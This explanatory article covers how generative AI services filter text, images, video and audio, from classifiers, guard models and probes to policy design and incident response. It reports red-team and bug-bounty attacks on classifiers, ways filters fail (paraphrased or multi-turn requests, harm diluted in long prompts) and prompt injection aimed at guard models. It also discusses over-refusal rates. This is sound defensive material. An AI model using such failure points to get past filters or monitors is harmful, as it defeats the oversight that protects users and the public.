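# Content filters and incident response for generative AI services: text, image, video and audio

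## How a request passes through filters and when a response begins

Generative AI services produce text, images, video or audio from a user's instructions, called prompts. The companies that run these services have written policies that forbid some uses, such as planning violence or making sexual images of children. They enforce these policies with content filters, which are software outside the generating model that checks what users send and what the model produces, and can block either. When a check finds signs of real danger, or when the checks fail, staff follow an incident response procedure, which can lead to a warning, a ban, a call to the police or the shutdown of a feature.

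### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user of a chat service uploads a photo of a neighbour and asks for a version in which the neighbour lies injured in the street. Companies arrange their checks differently, but those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have described publicly follow roughly the same sequence.

The service checks the user's account before any software examines the words of a request, and it blocks banned users at this stage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, stricter limits apply to users whom the company knows or predicts to be under 18, and the model refuses more often for accounts that the company rates as a higher cybersecurity risk. Vetted researchers can use "trusted access" programmes to do some biology and security work that the filters block for everyone else.

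The service checks the prompt next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that evaluate the request before it reaches the image model, and a request that breaks policy goes no further. A classifier is a model that scores how likely content is to belong to a category, such as threats. Uploaded files need separate checks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hash matching, in which software compares an uploaded image's digital fingerprint with those of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The neighbour's photograph would pass that test, and it is harmless on its own. The request is for a violent picture of a real person only when the photograph and the instruction are taken together, so the combined analysis of input images and prompts in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* is a useful addition.

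If the request passes the filters, the model may still decline it or give a safer answer. The company can also steer the model toward doing so. For example, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically add instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message.

Some checks run while the model is generating. Chat services usually stream a reply, showing the words as the model produces them. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs activation classifiers, which monitor numerical patterns inside the model during generation. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. All conversations also pass through a cascade, in which a first check that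 uses little compute screens all traffic and a second that uses more compute examines whatever the first flags. In OpenAI's version, a fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a guard model, a language model trained to judge whether content breaks a policy.

The service then checks the output separately. A picture arrives whole, so the service can hold it back until a guard model has examined it. With streamed text, the user may read the beginning of a reply before the filter detects forbidden content. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, sends segments of a reply to the user as the model completes them and stops the stream when the filter detects such content, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*.

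Users often notice only a delay. Some see a notice about an extra check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that this does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

Review can continue after a response is delivered, because some misuse is visible only across many messages. Anthropic looks for this misuse by summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries for each account. It uses this method for cyber misuse and for tools that let the model operate a computer. On Azure, algorithms look for signs of recurring abuse. If they find any, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs. AI models review the sample first, and human reviewers examine it where necessary.

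### Filters and refusals

A refusal is text that the generating model writes because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. A filter is a second system that can stop the exchange regardless of what the model would have written. Users can rarely tell the two apart, but the software that connects an app to the model can. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as ordinary text, a stop by a classifier ends the stream with a special code (confusingly named "refusal"), and input that fails validation returns an error.

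Anthropic returns classifier stops as successful responses, so monitoring based only on error rates will miss them. Azure returns an error when it blocks a prompt, as Microsoft documents, but when it blocks an output it usually returns a success with a marker attached. Two apps with the same amount of blocked traffic can therefore report very different numbers of blocks.

Companies keep both layers because the layers can fail on different requests. OpenAI trains its model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

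A test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 illustrates how the layers combine. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and a grading model judged each result by the consensus of ten judgements. In the standard mode, 685 of the 3,112 pictures broke policy. The image check detected 598 of these, and the prompt check detected 60 of the remaining 87, which left 27 undetected.

The company then tested a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons before it draws and is trained to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. Far fewer pictures broke policy (464 out of 6,944), but the filters caught a smaller share of them, 87.5% against 96.1% in the standard mode, perhaps because the remaining violations were harder to judge. Forbidden pictures that no check detected made up almost the same share of all pictures in both modes, about 0.9% in the standard mode and 0.8% in the thinking mode.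 Comparing only the filters would therefore have made the thinking mode look less safe. These rates do not describe ordinary traffic, because the prompts were adversarial, and they depend on the grading model having judged correctly.

### The basic measures

A filter acts only when a classifier's score exceeds a set threshold. Whether that threshold is good depends on two kinds of error, which a made-up example of 1,000 prompts can illustrate.

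| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of unfiltered traffic that is violating, here 100 in 1,000 items, or 10%. Recall is the share of violating items that the filter catches, 90 in 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, 45 in 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations, 90 in 135, or about 67%. A third of the flags in this example are therefore on harmless items, and if violations were rarer, the same filter would have lower precision. Lowering the threshold generally catches more violations but also flags more harmless items.

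Published results often cover only one of the two kinds of filter error. The results table for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives recall but no false positive rate, so it provides evidence of what gets past the checks but little indication of how many acceptable pictures they would block.

The moderation tool that OpenAI offers to app builders scores its confidence, from 0 to 1, that a category of content is present, so a high score does not necessarily mean a serious violation. A frame from a war film correctly scores above 0.8 for violence, but a service whose policy allows war films should let it through. Even a polite refusal can trigger a flag, because it discusses the harmful thing it declines to provide. OpenAI therefore tells builders to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

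Azure's filters instead sort content about hate, sex, violence and self-harm into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). The customer chooses the lowest level that the filter flags, so "low" is the strictest setting. Microsoft's overview of guardrails labels it the least restrictive, and a builder who relies on that label will get the reverse of what they intended.

### What a flag can trigger

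A flag is a filter's mark that an item, conversation or account may need action. The most common consequence to plan for is blocking the item, which software does automatically within seconds, using thresholds that staff or customers chose in advance.

Action against the account usually involves more judgement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure for ChatGPT in which trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, together with relevant patterns in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer review or find a violation. A violation may lead to a ban, which the user can appeal. Microsoft typically lets business customers explain or correct the abuse before it considers suspension, except in severe or recurring cases.

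A flag can also lead to help for a person or a report about them. The model can show a crisis line number without anyone's approval, but contacting someone outside the company requires human involvement. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's when its system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. It notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others. Cases with signs of serious harm first get a more detailed investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. A referral is a company's own decision to pass information about a user to the police or another authority.

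Finally, a flag can lead the provider to change the service. The people who build and run the product make that decision, since it affects every user. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team can work with the staff who train the models to alter the training or the system prompt when harmful outputs keep appearing. Before the launch of a computer-use tool, the team found that the tool could help people generate and distribute spam, so the team added new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. In an emergency, the company may switch a feature off for everyone.

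An incident is an event in which a service causes, or may soon cause, harm that calls for a response beyond routine filtering. Most filtering is routine, and a blocked prompt is not an incident on its own. Incident response begins when a person decides, or an automatic alarm signals, that blocking is not enough.

Some incidents concern one user. If a person describes a plan to attack a school, the filter may block the message, but the danger outside the service remains, and reviewers have to find out how serious and how near it is. Other incidents are failures of the service. Microsoft's Azure documentation explains that if the filtering system is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The app receives a normal success code, and the only sign that no check took place is an error message inside the response. An app that never looks for this message will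 show unfiltered output to all its users without raising an alarm. In this case there is nobody to ban and perhaps nobody to report. The urgent task is for engineers to contain the incident, which means stopping it from growing before anyone has repaired its cause.

One event can require action from both reviewers and engineers. If a user gets help planning an attack, reviewers must deal with that user, and engineers must assume the same request would work for others.

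### Who runs the filters

Three parties may share the work. The developer trains the model, including to refuse some requests. A cloud host may run the model on its own computers and sell access to it. The app builder puts the model into a product. One company does nearly all of this for ChatGPT, but a homework app or a customer service bot may depend on all three.

When builders buy access directly from the developer, the developer's checks still apply to their users. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. Builders can send a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI warns in its cybersecurity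 rules that it may temporarily suspend the entire organisation if requests lack these codes.

OpenAI advises builders to scramble email addresses or internal user names before using them as identifiers, so that it receives no personal information. As a result, OpenAI may see a threat but have only a code for the person who made it. The builder is then most likely to know who the user is.

Responsibilities are divided differently again when a cloud company hosts the model. On Azure, Microsoft runs both the filters and the later abuse monitoring. According to Microsoft, OpenAI cannot access prompts sent there, even when the model is OpenAI's. Microsoft employees do any human review. Customers with sensitive data can apply for an exemption from human review, which may leave only automated review. Builders on Azure choose the severity settings but need approval to turn the harm filters off. They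 must also decide what users see after a block and check that the filter ran.

For AI agents, which use tools such as search or email on a user's behalf, Microsoft offers four checkpoints: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. An agent's own settings completely replace those of the underlying model. If the builder sets violence checks only for input and output, nothing scans tool calls or tool responses for violence.

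Coverage also depends on the medium. The default filters Microsoft lists for OpenAI models on Azure all cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, at medium severity and in both prompts and outputs, but they differ in which other categories they cover.

| Medium | Further checks on prompts | Further measures on outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Attempts to override the model's rules | Detection of known text and code |
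| Images sent to a chat model | Override attempts; identifying people or inferring sensitive traits | None listed |
| Image generation | Override attempts; public figures; deceptive images of political candidates; art and studio characters; profanity | Content credentials, which record a picture's origin |
| Audio | Override attempts | Detection of known text and code |

These defaults exclude Whisper, a model that turns speech into text. Microsoft's documentation is not quite consistent, since its general overview exempts "audio models such as Whisper", which could include other audio models. Developers working with audio should test what the filter does. The list has no separate entry for video generation. For models that customers rent through Azure's serverless interface, Microsoft sets a medium threshold for text and a stricter, low threshold for images, and offers no content filtering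 for certain model types.

Builders who add their own filter face similar gaps. OpenAI's moderation tool accepts text and images but does not classify audio, and several of its categories, including hate, harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. For an image sent without text, the tool returns a score of 0 in those categories because it has not checked them. A builder who reads that score as a clean result will let such images through without checking them for that content.

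## Writing the rules that a filter enforces

A policy that simply forbids "violent content" is too vague for software to apply. It leaves open whether a boxing match, a war photograph or a murder in a detective story counts, and human reviewers would probably disagree about all three. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) describes writing precise rules as one of the biggest challenges for app builders, because it takes subject expertise and knowledge of AI. Imprecise rules can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or overly broad filtering.

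### The parts of a rule

A usable rule names a category and defines what belongs in it. Most rules also need severity levels, exceptions, and borderline examples of what the rule covers and what it doesn't. The table shows a made-up rule for an image generator, with severity levels loosely based on Adobe's definitions of mild, moderate and graphic gore.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | Gore |
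| Definition | Visible blood, wounds or damaged bodies, human or animal |
| Severity levels | Mild: a little blood. Moderate: blood-soaked clothing or surface wounds. Graphic: exposed organs or severed body parts |
| Action | Block graphic gore |
| Exception | Labelled anatomical diagrams |
| Just allowed | A soldier with a bloody bandage around one arm |
| Just forbidden | The same soldier with the arm torn off |

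The last two rows differ in only one fact, so they show which fact decides the verdict. This helps both the people who label training data for a classifier and a guard model that takes the policy as its instructions. A pair with many differences, such as a meadow and a beheading, would help them very little.

Exceptions are harder to write, because many depend on the user's purpose, which a filter cannot observe. They work better when they depend on something in the content. Clavata's *All in one example policy*, from a company that sells moderation software, turns part of a PG-13 film rating into a condition that software can check: blood, but not detailed injury. YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies* list other observable facts, such as how long the violence lasts, whether the uploader has blurred it, and whether the title or description makes clear that it is fiction. A newly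 generated clip has no title or description, so a generator's filter has less information to use. Adobe's rule on graphic gore avoids this problem because it depends on realism and applies "whether fictional or not".

A rule should also state what unit it covers, such as a single frame or a whole video. McDowell (2026) points out in *Moderation in Real Time* that a frame can look fine on its own and still be a problem in the context of the whole video.

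### Two schemes compared

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for the company's free moderation tool, defines 13 categories. Six cover text and images, and the other seven cover only text. Microsoft's *Content filter severity levels* defines Azure's four harm categories, all of which cover text and images.

| Subject | OpenAI's categories | Azure's treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | Harassment, hate, and a threatening version of each (text only) | One category |
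| Sexual content | Sexual content (text and images); sexual content involving minors (text only) | One category, with child abuse at the high level |
| Violence | Violence; graphic violence (text and images) | One category, which also covers weapons, terrorism and stalking |
| Self-harm | Promotion or depiction; stated intent; instructions (text and images) | One category |
| Advice on illegal acts | Illicit advice; illicit advice that involves violence or getting a weapon (text only) | No general category; instructions for violence count as violence |

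OpenAI's scheme mainly sorts content by kind, and some definitions settle a boundary with an example. Hostility toward people because of their race or religion is hate, for instance, but the same hostility toward chess players is harassment. Advice on shoplifting has a category of its own. It fits none of Azure's four, so a builder there who wanted to block it would need another tool, such as the custom categories described in Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*

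Separate categories let a service allow one kind of content and forbid a related kind. For example, a publisher of adult fiction can accept sexual text and still block any that involves minors. Azure's high severity level for sexual content covers both child abuse and detailed descriptions of sex between adults. On Azure, the publisher would therefore have to block both at that level or switch the category off, which would also remove this check for abuse.

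Azure's scheme mainly sorts content by severity. For violence in text, the technical specifications of sporting guns are rated safe, and a violent scene in a novel is rated low if it does not glorify the violence. Instructions for hurting someone are medium, and planning an attack is high. Unlike a single yes-or-no label for violence, these levels let a homework app block everything from low upward while a crime-fiction service using the same classifier blocks only high. They also let a company set a different action for each level, such as showing low content, sending medium content to a reviewer and blocking high content.

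OpenAI's subcategories provide a rough substitute. The war-film frame that scored above 0.8 for violence scored 0.38 for graphic violence, so a service could block graphic violence and allow the rest. A yes-or-no label is enough where degree does not matter, and Azure uses one for known song lyrics and articles.

A severity scale is only useful if it measures what the service's operators care about. Microsoft's *Harm categories* explains that a level reflects the consequences of showing the content. It describes a scale for text from 0 to 7, which the software can reduce to four levels by merging neighbouring ones. On the full scale, a line about Oedipus stabbing his eyes is a 2 for self-harm, and a message from a grieving person who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice is a 3. The four-level version rates both as low, so a service that blocks everything rated low or higher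 would block the grieving person's request for help.

That message would do little harm to a reader, but its writer may be in danger, which the scale does not measure. OpenAI's category for stated intent to self-harm comes closer to measuring that danger, although not everyone who has thoughts of self-harm intends to act on them. The strictest Azure setting also filters statements that defend an identity group, because they count as low severity on the hate scale.

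Severity levels also create more boundaries to define, and some of Microsoft's are unclear. Its example of a low-severity violent image is one showing the flags of ISIS or al-Qaeda, yet its list for the high level includes "Terrorism, Terrorist groups, and flags". A builder whose service handles news pictures would have to test which level the classifier assigns to images of these flags.

### The same question from three people

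Suppose a novelist, a student and someone planning violence each ask a chatbot, in the same words, how the attacker in a well-known mass shooting obtained the weapons. A filter that processes only that question must treat all three alike. A filter can treat them differently only if it also processes information that distinguishes them, either elsewhere in the request or in the surrounding conversation.

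OpenAI announced new limits for such questions on October 30, 2026, in a post that also reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in one quarter. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct a past attack for anyone, and that this includes which weapons the attacker used and how the attacker got them. The company planned to start introducing the changes within weeks. The table applies those limits and a literal reading of Azure's definitions to four versions of the request.

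| What the user writes | Azure's severity level | ChatGPT under the new limits |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a scene in which an invented character attacks an invented school | Low | Limits on past attacks do not apply |
| Asks how the real shooting affected the town | Medium, or safe if it counts as history | Can answer |
| Asks how the real attacker obtained the weapons | Medium, or safe if it counts as history | Withholds the details |
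| Asks the same after describing a plan to attack a workplace | High for the message that contains the plan | Withholds the details and may end the chat |

OpenAI's rule depends heavily on the detail requested. The student can still ask about victims, communities and warning signs. The novelist can invent an attack but cannot get a reconstruction of a real one. These limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking".

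Under Azure's definitions, references to known mass shootings count as medium even without praise, and the default setting blocks anything rated medium or higher. Read literally, these rules would block the student's question but allow the novelist's invented massacre. However, educational and historical material is supposed to count as safe, so the student's question fits two levels. A company that finds such an overlap in its own policy can resolve it by adding the question as a worked example.

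The rest of the conversation distinguishes the person planning violence. If recent chats contain warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It will also be able to end a chat in which a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement does not define a warning sign, even though these signs matter most in this case. OpenAI's moderation categories include stated intent to harm oneself but not stated intent to harm others, so an app builder would have to infer a plan from scores for violence, threats or illicit advice.

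### Rules that depend on age

The October announcement also set limits for teenagers. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems that someone could misuse, even when nothing suggests violent intent. Teenagers can still ask for help preventing violence or finding support. Adults get the more cautious answers only when their recent chats contain warning signs. OpenAI said it was working to apply the same caution to anyone it predicts is under 18, with or without such signs.

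Rules for younger users can cover additional subjects as well as set stricter limits. OpenAI's six model policies for teenagers include graphic violence and graphic sexual content, which many services restrict for adults too. They also cover harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods, some of which an adult service may have no rule on. Other rules depend on the age of the person depicted. Runway, which makes AI video tools, applies a stricter standard to harmful content whenever it depicts a child, whoever the user is.

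A rule that depends on the user's age works only if the service knows that age. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users into the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. The system estimates age from signals such as behaviour and keeps checking new signals.

Even a fairly accurate predictor would misplace many people. In an invented example, a service has 10 million users, of whom 8% are under 18. Its predictor identifies 90% of the teenagers and mistakes 3% of the adults for teenagers. It would correctly place 720,000 teenagers in the teen version and miss 80,000. It would also put 276,000 adults there, more than a quarter of everyone in the teen version. Lowering the predictor's threshold would protect more teenagers but misplace more adults. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI's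 announcement gives no number for adults wrongly treated as minors.

The company can also discover wrongly restricted adults more easily than missed teenagers. An adult who loses access to information has a reason to object and can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. A teenager whom the system takes for an adult has no reason to complain, so the company can't use complaints to estimate how many teenagers it misses. It would have to test its predictor on users whose ages it already knows.

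Age checks can also reduce privacy, since an adult wrongly classified as a minor may have to give personal information to another company to correct the mistake. OpenAI has said that safety and privacy sometimes conflict. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* accepts that this is partly true, but warns that people have used child safety as a pretext to weaken privacy protections.

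### When the rules and the filter disagree

Runway's policy of March 6, 2026 prohibited "graphic violence" and gore, with no exception for fiction. A filmmaker could not tell from it whether a sword fight was allowed. The company revised its rules in November. According to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026), the new rules explicitly allow violence common in mainstream storytelling, such as sword fights, shootouts and horror scenes, as long as the content is not designed to cause real harm. The limits on sexualised minors, non-consensual scenarios and gore without context did not change.

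By that account, Runway aimed to bring its written rules closer to what its systems already allowed. When rules are stricter than the filter, careful users avoid scenes that the software would have accepted, while less careful users make them and take a risk they may not know about. Runway reserves the right to suspend an account for any violation of its policy, so in principle it could have punished a user for a video that its filter had passed.

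Some filmmakers seem to have complained of the opposite, that the filter was inconsistent or too strict. In that case users cannot find the rule they have broken, and a studio cannot plan a production around the tool. Both kinds of mismatch also distort testing, because recall and precision depend on which items count as violations. If one tester follows the written policy and labels every bloody sword fight a violation, while another follows the company's actual practice and labels none, they get different results for the same filter.

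Runway also introduced a way for users to report wrongly blocked content and harmful content that the filter missed. The reports will probably overrepresent wrongful blocks, because a user who wanted a forbidden video and received it is unlikely to report the mistake.

A mismatch between the policy and the filter can return even if nobody edits the policy. OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation tool, so builders who rely on particular scores may need to recalibrate their thresholds. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in eight languages and cautions that accuracy may vary in others, so the same rule can have different effects depending on the user's language.

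### Broad rules and narrow rules

OpenAI's limit on reconstructing past attacks is deliberately broad. Anyone can claim to be a novelist and the service has no good way to check, so an exception for novelists would in practice cover everyone. Broad rules are also easier to apply consistently, and they may catch harmful requests that the policy's writers did not foresee. A novelist loses little, since the limit applies even to details that are available elsewhere online, but someone planning violence can look there too, which weakens the case for the rule.

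Narrow rules block fewer harmless requests and give users a clearer idea of what to expect. They work well when the content itself shows whether it breaks the rule. Software can check a generated sword fight for severed limbs, for example, so Runway has little reason to forbid sword fights in general. The case for a broad rule is stronger when the decision depends on a person's intention and a mistake could lead to deaths.

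The weapons limit for teenagers is harder to judge. It avoids the need to guess a teenager's intentions, but it may affect a 16-year-old who hunts with a parent or is writing about medieval sieges. How many such users it affects will depend on what OpenAI counts as "practical" information.

A company can also flag more content than it blocks. It might flag every discussion of a past attack, have reviewers read the ones with warning signs, and block only requests for operational detail. The filter would then refuse fewer students and novelists, but staff would read more private conversations, most of them harmless.

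## Filtering text

A company needs software to apply its rules to every message. The methods range from lists of forbidden words, which cost almost nothing to run, to language models that read the whole policy before each decision. The more expensive methods usually handle meaning and context better, but they cost too much or are too slow to run on all traffic, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google combine them with cheaper checks.

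### Blocklists and trained classifiers

A blocklist is a list of words, phrases or patterns that software searches for in each message. It needs very little computing power, staff can add a term within minutes, and anyone can see which term caused a block. It suits text that has almost no innocent use, such as the address of a known scam website.

Blocklists work badly when harmless and harmful messages use the same words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests filters for Google's Gemini models on harmless questions that resemble requests for help with cyberattacks. One is how the 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exploited a software flaw. A blocklist containing "exploited" would stop that question, but it would miss a request for help with a real attack that used none of the listed words.

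A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company trained its free moderation model on a mixture that included expert labels, targeted synthetic examples and real-world data with identifying details removed.

The model's accuracy varies widely by category. OpenAI reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises a classifier's precision across different levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of test examples that belong to the category. On text, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.875 for violence, but only 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Differences in how rare the content was in the test data may explain some of the gap, because rarity lowers this measure. The tests date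 from September 2024, so they don't show how the model performs on newer material.

Classifiers can also learn misleading associations. If the training data mention an ethnic group mostly in insults, the model may treat the group's name as a sign of hate. To reduce this bias, OpenAI generated sentences from templates such as "... is selfish", which counted as hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object such as a blanket. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the average score of an earlier version of the classifier on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

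A trained classifier can apply only the categories it has learned. To enforce a new rule, such as ChatGPT's limit on reconstructing past attacks, a company would have to collect labelled examples and retrain the classifier.

### Guard models

Guard models are built on general language models, so they can often detect a forbidden request in unfamiliar wording. Open guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard sort prompts or responses into safety categories (*Beyond Unsafe Detection*, 2026). To build one, a developer can put each message into a template that describes the task and train a language model to produce the verdict as its next word. The probability of a "harmful" verdict is then used as the score. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper from Anthropic.

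A guard model needs more than a list of categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces an open guard model, points out that a category such as cyber abuse contains both harmful and legitimate requests, so its name does not show where the boundary lies. Before generating any training data, HaloGuard's developers defined each boundary with rules that specify the behaviour to block and the contexts to allow, such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion.

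A more capable model does not always make a better filter. Kramár and colleagues gave two Gemini models the same instructions for detecting requests for cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short attack requests and wrongly flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 6.7% of those questions but missed 16.0% of the attacks. Both flagged 0.3% or less of ordinary short prompts.

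The main drawback of guard models is cost. If the guard model is about as capable as the model it protects, checking every exchange could double the cost of the service.

### Models that read the policy

Some guard models receive the policy together with the content and reason in writing before choosing a label. Staff can change a rule by editing the policy, without new training data. OpenAI released two open models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and uses a similar model called Safety Reasoner internally.

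OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares these models with general-purpose ones. Two of its tests use F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A filter with 90% recall and 67% precision has an F1 of about 77%. The comparison used ToxicChat, a public dataset of questions users sent to an open-source chatbot, and a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022. A third test, on OpenAI's internal data, gave each model several policies at once.

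| Model | F1, 2022 dataset | F1, ToxicChat | All policies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 82.9% | 79.3% | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.9% | 79.9% | 43.6% |
| Safety Reasoner | 82.8% | 81.3% | 52.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 79.8% | 81.0% | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.4% | 76.7% | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.7% | 75.9% | 32.1% |

The safeguard models did better in all three tests than the general gpt-oss models OpenAI made them from. The larger safeguard model had almost no advantage over the smaller one on the two public datasets, so a builder with a single policy may gain little by paying for the larger model.

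The last column understates the model's accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counts as correct only if the model applies every policy correctly. A model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right 47% of the time. Even so, builders who want one model to apply many policies should measure its accuracy with all of them loaded.

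OpenAI's comparison includes no small classifier trained for a single task. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. A policy-reading model is therefore most useful when a rule is new, changes often, or has few labelled examples.

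Reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases, OpenAI lets the user continue while Safety Reasoner checks the content, then intervenes if the content is unsafe.

The written reasoning can help staff find ambiguous rules, but it is not a reliable record of why the model made a decision. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model received.

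Another risk is that the content under review may contain instructions aimed at the guard model. In a chat test of resistance to such instructions, the smaller safeguard model passed about 51% of cases, and the general model of the same size passed 64%. OpenAI did not run this test on classification tasks, so builders should run it themselves.

### Probes

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations for each token, a word or part of a word. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

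score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the function that converts the total to a score.

Probes need little extra computation because the generating model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model would need about 377,000 calculations per token. Running even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion per token, some 21,000 times as many.

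Turning thousands of token scores into one decision is difficult. Averaging works poorly on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the signal from one harmful passage. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 13.7% of short attack requests and 99.1% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. Another design averaged the scores within windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the most relevant tokens, and used the highest window's score. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks. Relying on peak scores can cause false alarms, however, because a long harmless text offers many chances for a falsely high score. One design that used the individual highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

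The ten-token design and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. The ten-token design did worse than Flash on harder material. It missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several messages, compared with 13.5% for Flash, and 42.5% of requests that another model had rewritten to disguise their purpose, compared with 20.7%.

Only a company that runs the generating model can use a probe on it, so a builder who buys access to a closed model has to rely on the provider's probe. Changing the model also changes its activations, so the provider will generally have to retrain the probe.

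### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples, so developers can build a filter without waiting for real violations. The process starts with a "constitution", a policy in ordinary language that lists forbidden and permitted subjects. For chemical weapons, it lists purifying restricted chemicals as forbidden and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted.

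A language model without safety training writes questions on all these subjects, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes accidental refusals. Software then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known methods of evasion. The developers mix in harmless messages from contractors and train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. When the rules change, they can generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

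Sharma and colleagues tested two versions, the first of which was an early prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the safeguards on most questions in a subject. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public service.

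The later version covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to under 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it increased refusals by about 19, or 0.38 percentage points. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the filter took 23.7% more computation.

People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the low refusal rate for harmless requests was measured on the later version, which faced automated attacks. These results therefore don't show that one system withstood that much human attack while refusing almost no harmless requests. Anthropic later reported that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty programme for the first generation.

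### What the successor changed

The original system judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was clear only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of an answer together with the prompt. This made the filter harder to evade but increased the computation it needed by half. They then reduced the computation with a cascade, and reduced it further by replacing the cascade's small screening model with a probe.

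At each stage, people tried to find high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
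| Cascade with a small screening model | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost has fallen. Anthropic estimates that using the final system to protect Claude Opus 4 would cost roughly 1% as much as running the model itself.

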